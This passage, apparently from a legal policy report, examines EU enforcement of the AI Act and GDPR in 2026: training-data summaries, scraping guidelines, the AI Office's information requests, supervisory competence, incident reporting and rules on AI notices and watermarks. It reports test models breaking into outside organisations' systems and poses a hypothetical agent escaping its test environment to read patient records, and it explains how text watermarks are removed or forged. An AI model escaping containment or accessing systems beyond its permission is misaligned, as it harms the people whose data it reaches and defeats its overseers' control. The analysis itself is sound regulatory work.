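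By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that uses the same method, had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The large providers now publish summaries for many models, but the summaries get mediocre grades. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The small French developer Pleias got an A+ for both.

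The tracker also lists 46 models for which the lab found no summary, including several of Google's Gemini models. That count is preliminary and may be too high, since one summary can cover several models and some versions of older models may not need a summary until August 2027.

The grades show how well a provider filled in the template, not how much people who appear in the training data can learn from it. The image-generator company Bria AI, which trains on licensed data, got an A for usefulness in the original study, but the template requires very little information about licensed data. Small open projects also have an easier task if they train mostly on public datasets and have few commercial secrets. None of this explains why the large providers left the domain list empty.

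The AI Office is looking into the summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab. The Commission's first information requests in August also concerned copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Objections to the draft guidelines

Scraping companies object to the new role of robots.txt. *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, published by the scraping company Zyte, points out that the EDPB considers such signals in both data minimisation and the legitimate-interest test. The objection has merit, because site operators block crawlers for many reasons unrelated to privacy, such as saving bandwidth or selling the content themselves. The rule might also strengthen companies that already hold the most personal data, since a large platform could block everyone else's crawlers while continuing to train on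 its users' posts, as Meta does.

On the other hand, a company that ignored refusals would override the one signal a small site can easily give. The draft also stops short of a ban. In October the EDPB issued a four-page version for developers, and *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes that version's advice to avoid such sites as a recommendation.

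*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary from Privacy World, argues that the EDPB essentially reserves the disproportionate-effort exception to the duty to inform people for archiving, research and statistics, and leaves everyone else with a website notice "read by no one". The first claim goes too far, because the EDPB applies the exception to an ordinary AI developer in its example of the twenty-year-old forum pages. The second is hard to rebut, because the teacher in Portugal would have to visit the website of every company that might have scraped her data. A searchable list of domains would shorten each visit but wouldn't tell her which companies to check.

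The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, thinks the draft is too lenient. In comments it announced on 30 October, it urged the EDPB to say more firmly when companies cannot lawfully scrape data for AI training, which in its view is nearly always. By contrast, the draft includes an example of a text-based system that would generally pass the balancing test, according to PPC Land. The system's developer uses only freely accessible pages on which people have manifestly made their data public, takes precautions against memorisation and discloses its sources.

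EPIC complains more specifically about data brokers, who scrape huge datasets and sell them for many purposes. The guidelines cover brokers only if they train models themselves. The GDPR still applies to brokers, and the guidelines cover developers that buy their datasets. But most of the EDPB's advice on collecting less data applies before scraping starts. A developer that buys a dataset can filter its own copy, but the broker keeps the original and can sell it to others.

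## The AI Office's first requests to model makers

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its powers over model providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned copyright and the training-data summaries that companies had not published. Others concerned safety, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that models they were testing had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations.

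### What the AI Office asked

The Commission did not at first name the recipients. MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

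Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv more about the contents. The copyright questions went to the 30-odd companies, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model;
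- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that not every provider had received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Foo (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. Both companies still received requests, as did several Chinese firms, which Virkkunen confirmed in October, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Euronews linked the requests to the July incidents, but Virkkunen listed the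 same subjects in October as in August, so these may well be the same letters.

In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with more pointed questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company can answer most of the August questions by sending its existing policies, but not the question about the number of incidents.

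### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Legal experts disagree on whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from its test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but a company that meant to keep its model in a sealed environment can say it never intended such a test.

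But the exclusion ends once the model is on the market, so it does not cover later tests of a released model. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate risks that stem from development, which would mean little if the exclusion covered everything done in the laboratory. The Commission therefore seems to have a strong legal basis for acting on released models. It would have a harder time proving a breach involving an unreleased model, but it can still ask a company that has other models on the market how it tests and secures those models.

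### From a request to a fine

The Commission does not have to start with a formal request. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice", and intends to continue them now that it has stronger powers. If talking is not enough, the AI Act offers these steps:

1. **Request (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
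2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself, with access through an interface or even to the source code, and can bring in independent experts. It may do so if the answers to a request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, in which the member states are represented.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with Article 53, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.
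4. **Fine (Article 101).** Before it can impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear it.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties without first taking the other steps, such as testing the model. The Next Web points out that a company also risks a fine for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. These powers change the Commission's position in negotiations. Before it had them, it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, until the company agreed in June 2026.

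It is less clear what would have happened to a company that ignored the August letter, which the AI Office titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from others and requires the provider to reply. According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to answer, but if they do not, the Commission sends a second request before it can fine them. A company that ignored the first letter would therefore probably have had another chance to answer before being fined.

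Recall is the most drastic measure. It works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not reliably for copies that people have downloaded.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each company that received a letter, although other parts of the AI Office can handle copyright. The European Commission has also set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. Recital 29 of the AI Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but gives no number.

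Three dozen people can read the replies from 30 companies, but checking whether the replies are true is much harder. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify details such as how much computation a company used and what its evaluations found. The signatories also want the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market. But in November the Commission was still collecting information about the incidents.

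### One supervisor for the chatbot and its model

Under the original Article 75, different authorities could have supervised ChatGPT and the model inside it. The article gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider also made the model, but did not expressly exclude national authorities. The amended article makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It applies to whole corporate groups, so a firm cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary.

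National authorities keep some systems even if one company made both parts:

- AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- systems provided by police and border authorities, and by financial institutions to the extent that financial supervisors are responsible for them;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

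These exceptions do not apply to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, for which the AI Office is always responsible.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, but it covers deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If a school uses ChatGPT to grade essays, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the national authority supervises the school. Under Recital 31, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises systems that EU institutions use. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) had asked lawmakers to put this in Article 75, where it would be binding, but they left it in the recital.

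The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. Under Article 75a it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Under Article 75c it can fine a company that defies an order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain neither power. The office could therefore inspect OpenAI's Dublin premises on suspicion that ChatGPT breaches the Act, but not solely to find out how OpenAI documented the model. The same records will often concern both the system and the model.

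If a company offers commitments to fix the problem, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case under Article 75b. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them. Article 75d entitles the company to see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents, and requires the Office to publish its decisions.

The EDPB and the EDPS accepted that supervision of such systems would benefit from centralisation, but worried that national authorities could do nothing if the AI Office failed to act. Lawmakers partly addressed this concern by letting a market surveillance authority with well-founded suspicions ask the AI Office to look into a system. Within four months, the office must either say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. The national authority still cannot take over the case, and will have to decide early whether the matter can wait that long. By comparison,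 the Italian data-protection authority got ChatGPT offline within days.

### What a data-protection authority can obtain

A provider might answer the AI Office's copyright questions with a full list of the domains it scraped, including a forum for people with a chronic illness. A data-protection authority would want to see that list, but the AI Office has no express duty to pass it on, or even to tell the authority that it exists.

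The authority can demand the list from the company. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles it to any information it needs for its tasks, and recital 36 of the European Union's AI Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not limit this power. Demanding the list is by far the best route, but it works better if the authority knows what to ask for. OpenAI told the Garante where its training data came from only after a second formal request. If the company has an EU base, the lead authority usually has to make the request, so an authority in another country depends on the lead authority's priorities.

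Article 77 of the AI Act offers a second route, for authorities that protect fundamental rights. It originally covered only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, and let these authorities ask companies directly for their AI Act documents. The AI Omnibus removed the reference to high-risk systems but made these authorities go through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the company.

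The wider wording is of limited help, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system and the AI Act requires little documentation for it. The detailed documentation concerns the model, which has no market surveillance authority. Even for ChatGPT as a system, it is unclear whom a data-protection authority should ask. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act limits "market surveillance authority" to national bodies, whereas recital 33 gives the AI Office "the same role and responsibility" for the systems it supervises. The recital supports sending the request to the AI Office, and any other reading would leave nobody to answer it.

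The remaining routes are open only to market surveillance authorities:

| Provision | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data-protection authorities | Information directly from the company, for GDPR purposes |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights, including data-protection authorities | AI Act documents, through the market surveillance authority |
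| AI Act, Article 75(2a) | Market surveillance authorities | A request that the AI Office assess a system it supervises, with a reply within four months |
| AI Act, Article 75(3) | Market surveillance authorities | Information about a model, within 30 days, if they cannot otherwise finish investigating a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 88 | Market surveillance authorities | A request that the Commission use its powers over a model |

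The European Commission likewise says that national competent authorities, the bodies that enforce the AI Act, can ask the AI Office to request information about a model on their behalf. A data-protection authority is one of these bodies only if its country has given it that job. Even then, Article 88 limits it to requests that help with its tasks under the AI Act, so it could not use the article to get the list of domains for a GDPR case. A data-protection authority without that job that suspects a breach of the AI Act can do little more than use the complaint tool that the AI Office offers to everybody.

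**Limits on use.** Even if the AI Office shares what it knows, Article 75a(8) bars anyone from using information collected under that article for purposes other than those of the AI Act. This limit covers what the office learns about systems such as ChatGPT, but not the domain list, because the provider supplied that under Article 91. The Commission must still protect trade secrets in the list.

Article 75a(8) is hard to reconcile with Article 77, which is meant to let other authorities use AI Act documents for their own work. One way to do so is to treat access under Article 77 as one of the AI Act's purposes. A company facing a GDPR fine based on such documents would surely contest that reading.

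Competition law suggests a compromise. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information the Commission had collected for its own proceedings as evidence in theirs, but could treat it as a reason to open a case. If the court applied the same approach here, a data-protection authority that learned of the patients' forum from the AI Office could demand the proof from the company under the GDPR.

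### One break-in, two reports

The AI Act and the GDPR both require companies to report certain incidents, and an authority could learn about a problem that way without asking. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test environment, enters the booking system of a chain of dental practices and reads the records of 20,000 patients. The developer and the dental chain then have different duties:

| | Incident report, AI Act, Article 55 | Data-breach notice, GDPR, Article 33 |
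|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a model with systemic risk | The controller of the affected data, here the dental chain |
| What triggers it | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | Unauthorised access to personal data, or their loss or disclosure, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, as appropriate, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act | The data-protection authority |
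| Deadline | Without undue delay | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours |
| Must someone tell the people affected? | No | Yes, if the risk to them is high |

The AI Act sets no fixed number of days for model providers to report serious incidents. Signatories of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. For the dental chain's break-in, a signatory could report two days later than the GDPR normally allows.

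The more serious problem is that the GDPR's 72 hours start only when the dental chain becomes aware of the breach. The developer may be the only one who knows, because it has the logs of what its agent did. Article 55 requires it to tell the AI Office but not the dental chain. If the developer waits a month before telling the chain, the data-protection authority and the patients may also wait a month without anyone missing the 72-hour deadline.

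If the agent copied the records into those logs, the developer now holds health data itself and will struggle to find a legal ground under the GDPR for keeping it, except perhaps for as long as an investigation requires. It is not clear that the developer must file a breach notice, since the security that failed was the dental chain's.

As with the ChatGPT bug, it is unclear whether the break-in counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if the agent only read the records and damaged nothing. The AI Office would have to decide whether the break-in led to a breach of data-protection law, and it would make sense for the Office to ask a data-protection authority first.

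The AI Act does require such contact for high-risk systems. Under Article 73, a market surveillance authority that receives a report of an incident involving a breach of fundamental-rights rules must inform the authorities that protect those rights. The amended Article 75 extends this duty to reports that the AI Office receives about the high-risk systems it supervises. Article 55 has no equivalent for incidents involving models.

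In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96 and requiring a report only if the breach is likely to cause a high risk. Data-protection authorities would then learn of fewer breaches and learn of them later.

### Can sincere cooperation fill the gap?

Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU and its member states to help each other carry out tasks that arise from the treaties. This duty of sincere cooperation binds the Commission as well as national authorities.

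The Court of Justice explained some of what the duty requires in practice in its 2023 judgment on Meta. Germany's competition authority had examined whether Meta's use of personal data complied with the GDPR. The court allowed this, but held that the authority had to consult the competent data-protection authority and could not contradict its decisions. The data-protection authority had to respond within a reasonable time, or the competition authority could continue its investigation.

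The AI Office would probably have to do the same if it needed to decide a GDPR question, as in the case of the dental records, but most of its work raises no such question. It can judge whether a provider protects its model against theft without knowing whether the provider had a legal basis for using its training data. For that judgment, it has no obvious reason to contact the Irish authority about the patients' forum.

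A 1990 ruling goes further. The court held that the Commission had to help a Dutch judge who was investigating fraud over fishing quotas, and to hand over its inspection reports unless it could show compelling reasons not to. A data-protection authority could cite this ruling when it asks the AI Office for documents. The Commission would reply that the ruling concerned a judge, not a regulator, and that the AI Act now contains specific rules on confidentiality and, for AI systems, on the use of information. Those rules would not justify refusing every request, but they would give the Commission many arguments for refusing.

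The duty of sincere cooperation therefore helps an authority that knows what it wants from the AI Office and has time for a dispute, but it is much less useful to an authority that does not know the AI Office has opened a case.

### A duty to notify

Mazur's *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime* identifies this lack of contact as a weakness of the AI Act. No provision directly ensures that data-protection authorities and the AI Office tell each other when they start proceedings about general-purpose models or systems. Mazur proposes a mandatory notification procedure, which would matter most in countries where the data-protection authority is not a market surveillance authority. The procedure could also prevent inconsistent decisions under the two laws.

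The proposal's main strength is its modesty. A notice could consist of the company's name, the product and the subject of the case, which would reveal few trade secrets. Nobody would have to settle the meaning of Article 75a(8) first. A data-protection authority that received a notice could put its own questions to the company under the GDPR. Lawmakers would also have a precedent in Article 73, which already contains a similar duty for certain incidents.

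The AI Office made its August requests before any formal investigation. If it had to notify other authorities only when it opened formal proceedings, data-protection authorities could have learned of the requests only from the press. A duty to notify them of every request would work better, and a few dozen notices would not overwhelm anybody. However, a notice would not give authorities the documents themselves, so a company could still tell each regulator only what that regulator asked for.

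In their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS had asked, less specifically, for close coordination between the AI Office and the competent data-protection authorities whenever a system poses risks to privacy. They also wanted the EDPB to have observer status on the AI Board. They feared that sending Article 77 requests through market surveillance authorities would cause inefficiencies, and wanted those authorities to pass requests on without judging whether they were necessary. Lawmakers added the phrase "without undue delay" and a guarantee of the authorities' independence and powers, but did not expressly rule out such judgements. The amended Article 75 requires the AI Office to consult authorities "involved in the application of this Regulation" where appropriate, but does not mention data-protection authorities.

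### The case for central supervision

There are still good reasons to put one office in charge. The European Commission argues that centralisation reduces fragmentation for developers, and the ChatGPT case supports this, since the national data-protection authorities needed a task force to coordinate their investigations. A fault in a chatbot may also come from the underlying model, and an office that supervises both can investigate the model without asking another authority for access. Few member states could build a team capable of testing the most advanced models, and 27 such teams would compete for the same small group of specialists.

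The strongest objection is that the AI Office lacks independence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. If trade concerns made the Commission hesitate to act against an American company, no national authority could enforce the AI Act's rules on models in its place.

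Data-protection authorities could still act under the GDPR, which is a reason to keep them informed. Centralisation would make this easier, because the AI Office could notify all the national authorities through a single notice to the EDPB.

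## Chatbot notices and labels on generated content

The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company made the model inside it, and national authorities supervise most of the others. For an ordinary chatbot, the AI Act duties they check are mainly those in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Some of these duties fall on the provider of a system and others on the deployer:

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Exceptions |
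|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Anyone who interacts directly with the system | The situation is obvious; or the law authorises the system for fighting crime, unless the public uses it to report crimes |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | Anyone who may come across the content | Standard editing; no substantial change to the user's input; authorised crime-fighting |
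| Announce emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by face or body, for instance into age groups) | Deployer | Everyone exposed to the system | Crime-fighting that the law permits |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Everyone exposed to them | Authorised crime-fighting; a more discreet label is enough for evident art, fiction and satire |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Readers | A human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility; authorised crime-fighting |

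The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this short article in fifty pages. The Commission approved them on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply. They are not binding, so a court may interpret the article differently.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The first duty covers systems that hold a two-way exchange with a person, such as chatbots, voice assistants and companion robots. It does not cover spam filters. It also does not cover a tool that suggests replies to a human call-centre agent, because the customer is dealing with the agent. Giving an employee the option to step in does not exempt a firm from the notice; the employee must actually review the AI's answers and send them.

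A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. An average member of the audience must have almost no doubt that the system is an AI. A provider cannot use the exception for a system open to the general public if the audience includes children or others who may not recognise an AI. The exception therefore covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but presumably not ChatGPT, even though few of its users expect a human.

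One clear sentence before the first exchange is usually enough to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, "this system uses LLMs" is too technical, and people will miss a line in the terms and conditions. Companion apps and chatbots that give financial or health advice will probably need reminders during the conversation. Providers must also design a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user asks.

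Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table, for example, should say that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling. A company could contest the second disclosure, because Article 50 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system.

### What needs a machine-readable mark

The provider of an AI system must mark the text, images, audio and video that the system generates or alters, even if the system is open source. A company that makes only the model has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to build in marks that other firms can use. The provider must also make a detection tool available so that others can read the marks.

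The exceptions for editing depend on whether the edit changes the meaning. According to the European Commission, a summary of an article needs a mark but a translation does not. Colourising a black-and-white photograph needs no mark, but removing a person from it does if that changes what the picture conveys.

The marking duty does not cover source code, single words, image captions or messages that only machines read. A company also does not have to mark strictly technical material that stays within a small group of professionals. For systems already on the market in August 2026, the duty began only on 2 December.

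### How the marks work and how they fail

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, gives the technical details. The two main methods for marking generated content are embedded metadata and watermarks.

A system can attach metadata to each file it generates, stating which tool made the file and when. Under the C2PA standard, which a coalition of technology and media companies developed, the metadata carries a cryptographic signature, so software can detect whether someone has altered it. Any program that supports the standard can read the metadata. Because the metadata is separate from the picture itself, it can be lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some websites strip it from uploaded files. Text that a user copies out of a chat window has no file to carry metadata.

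A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny changes across many pixels, which people do not notice but a detector can find. It can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, but heavy editing or running the image through a second image generator may destroy it.

Text offers less room to hide a mark. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and the system makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. People writing without the key pick favoured tokens about half the time, so in 200 tokens they will use about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. If a detector that has the key counts 140, chance is not a plausible explanation. In a reply of 20 tokens, the same 70% share would be 14, and a human would reach at least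 that number by chance about 6% of the time, so a detector cannot reliably judge a short chatbot answer.

Watermarks in text are also weak where the model has little choice of words, as when it quotes a statute. Paraphrasing the text with another model replaces many of the favoured tokens and can remove the mark. If a company has published its model's parameters, users can run the model themselves and switch the watermark off. Someone who works out the watermark's pattern could also add it to a genuine text or photograph to discredit it.

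A forger with access to a detector can keep altering a fake until it passes, but the public gains little from a detector that only the company can use. The European Commission wants public detectors that ideally run on a person's own device, which would help journalists but also make a forger's trial and error easier. Until common standards for watermarks exist, the Commission lets companies use their own detectors, as long as these work with other companies' detectors.

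Article 50 requires the marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Metadata is interoperable but not very robust, and watermarks are roughly the opposite, so most providers will need both. The Commission accepts metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. Even both methods together will miss a lot of content, so the absence of a mark does not prove that a human made something.

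### Who signed the code

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. OpenAI is one of them. It uses C2PA metadata together with SynthID, a watermark that Google developed, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI had extended these methods to audio by August and planned to add other formats, such as text, as standards matured. Article 50 already covers text, so the company would have to argue that marking text well enough is not yet technically feasible. Given how text watermarks work, its case would be reasonable for short answers and weaker for long articles.

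The code is voluntary and has one section for providers, on marking, and one for deployers, on labels. A company can sign either section but cannot pick individual commitments from it. If a company signs, authorities will mainly check whether it does what the code requires. A company that does not sign has to justify its own methods, as with the code for general-purpose models, but the European Commission warns that here different national authorities will each assess them individually. The Commission also expects such a company to compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps.

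### Emotion recognition

The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition therefore covers a telephone system that infers from a customer's tone of voice that they are angry, but not a chatbot that infers this from typed words. The company using the telephone system must inform callers by the time the analysis starts. A games company could give this notice in a pop-up before the game, and a museum could put a sign at each entrance.

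The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Elsewhere such systems count as high-risk, but the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the notice is the main protection the Act offers a caller. The notice does not give the caller a right to refuse the analysis, so a caller who objects has to rely on the GDPR or end the call.

### Deepfakes and published text

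Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition applies even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. The deployer's label must be visible or audible without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented politician would therefore need a label, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. This reading fits the aim of preventing deception, since viewers cannot easily check whether a person exists. But it is hard to reconcile with the wording, and an advertiser who used an invented face has a good argument against it. A picture also counts as a deepfake if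 it makes a real product look better than it is, so the rule could affect a large share of AI-assisted advertising.

Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it must not spoil the work. A film with a digital copy of a dead actor could carry a notice at the start. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary rules apply.

The largest gap is that private individuals are not deployers. The Commission's examples of private use include deepfakes that people post on social media, so a private person can post a fake video of a mayor without a label. Article 50 does not require the platform to add one either, since it only distributes the video. The provider of the video generator must still mark the file. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to address the risks of such content, so a platform might detect the mark, if it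 has survived, and add its own label.

An unlawful deepfake remains unlawful with a label, as in the case of sexual images made without consent.

The rule on text is narrower and covers only published text that informs the public about matters such as politics, health or the economy, not novels or most advertising. A chatbot's news summary for a single user does not count as published. If a newspaper's website posts an AI summary of a report about the town council, the summary needs a label unless someone has reviewed it and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, so a spell-check is not enough. If an AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

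Most serious publishers will be able to use this exception, so readers will rarely learn that an AI wrote an article. This can be defended because a named publisher is responsible for errors, whoever drafted the text. But outsiders cannot see how carefully an editor checked an article, so a publisher can skip the check to save money and still avoid the label.

### What the GDPR requires in addition

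The AI notice can be one sentence, but the GDPR requires much more information. Article 13 applies to data that people provide themselves, including what they type into a chatbot. The operator must give them much the same information that Article 14 requires from a company that scrapes the web, but must do so when it collects the data. The information includes who receives the conversations and whether they are sent outside the EU.

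Article 14 of the GDPR also covers information that one person types about another. If a customer tells a bank's chatbot that her ex-husband has stopped paying maintenance, the bank now holds information about him that he did not supply. In principle, the bank would have to inform him, although exceptions for disproportionate effort and professional secrecy may apply.

Neither article expressly requires the operator to disclose that it uses an AI. The operator must mention automated decision-making and explain its logic only if the system makes decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The AI notice does not cover what happens to the conversation. A provider may leave out the AI notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but Article 13 excuses the operator only from giving information the person already has.

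The GDPR also limits how companies fulfil the AI Act's duties. The European Commission rules out watermarks that let a company trace a picture to the user who ordered it, for example through an account number, because the mark should show that content is artificial, not who made it. A detection tool must delete any other personal data once it has finished the check. Even with a clear label, an advertiser that makes a deepfake of a living person needs a legal ground for using that person's data and must inform them.

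### Example: a bank's chatbot

Suppose a Spanish bank builds a customer chatbot on an American company's language model and puts it on its website under the bank's own name. The bank is then both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, and the controller of the customers' data. The American company is the provider of the model and probably the bank's processor for the conversations.

Spain's draft law on AI gives the supervision of Article 50 to AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a law firm's commentary. The resulting notices are:

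| Notice | Who gives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are chatting with an AI system", before the first exchange and when a customer asks; probably also reminders during financial advice | The bank, as provider | AESIA |
| Machine-readable marks in the answers, and a way to detect them | The bank, as provider | AESIA |
| Privacy notice to customers (GDPR, Article 13) | The bank, as controller | Spanish data-protection authority |
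| Information for other people whom customers mention (Article 14), unless an exception applies | The bank, as controller | Spanish data-protection authority |
| Label on AI-written market reports that the bank publishes without human review | The bank, as deployer | AESIA |
| Notice of emotion recognition, if the bank adds a telephone line that analyses callers' voices | The bank, as deployer | AESIA or the financial supervisor |
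| Notice that a high-risk system helps decide on a loan, from December 2027, if the bank uses the chatbot for credit scoring | The bank, as deployer | Financial supervisor |
| Technical information for the bank and a public summary of the training data | The model's maker | AI Office |
| Information for people whose data the model's maker used for training (GDPR) | The model's maker, as controller | Its lead data-protection authority, or any national authority if it has no EU base |

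The marks will be the hardest part for the bank. A watermark of the kind described above has to be added while the model generates the text, so the bank depends on the model's maker for it. The bank may rely on the maker's mark but remains responsible if the mark is inadequate. It could instead log every answer and let people check a text against the log, since the AI Act's preamble mentions logging as one technique. But the log would contain confidential conversations, and the bank would have to prevent outsiders from using the checking tool to guess what a customer had asked.

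Which authority supervises a bank's chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. Marcelin notes that the special arrangement for financial institutions concerns high-risk systems, so CMS is too broad when it writes that central banks should supervise banks that use AI. The general authority is responsible for a chatbot that explains account fees, because that chatbot is not high-risk. If the bank later lets it assess loan applications, the financial supervisor becomes responsible for that function.

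If the bank had instead put the American company's finished chatbot on its website, unchanged and under that company's name, the American company would have to provide the AI notice and mark the chatbot's output, and the AI Office would check that it did. The bank would still have to give its customers the privacy notice.

### The EDPB's request

The AI Act lets each member state choose its market surveillance authorities. But in a few sensitive areas, such as law enforcement, border control and justice, the state must normally choose its data-protection authority or a body that is just as independent.

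In July 2024, the month the Act was published, the EDPB asked for a considerably larger role for data-protection authorities. It wanted them to supervise the high-risk systems in those sensitive areas, and it asked governments to consider them for most other high-risk uses, especially those likely to affect people's data. It also wanted them to be the single point of contact for the public and other countries. The EDPB cited their independence and their experience with AI, and added that they would need more staff and money.

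Governments went in different directions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the designations, and other sources describe these choices:

| Country | Main authority | Role of the data-protection authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral bodies | Coordinates them jointly with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, which is the contact point | Draft law of April 2026 |
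| Germany | Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy | Not the central authority | In force since July 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Not the central authority | In force since October 2025 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a new National AI Office to coordinate them | One of the 15 | Bodies named by September 2025 |
| Spain | AESIA, an agency established in 2023 | Not the central authority | Draft law, as of June 2026 |

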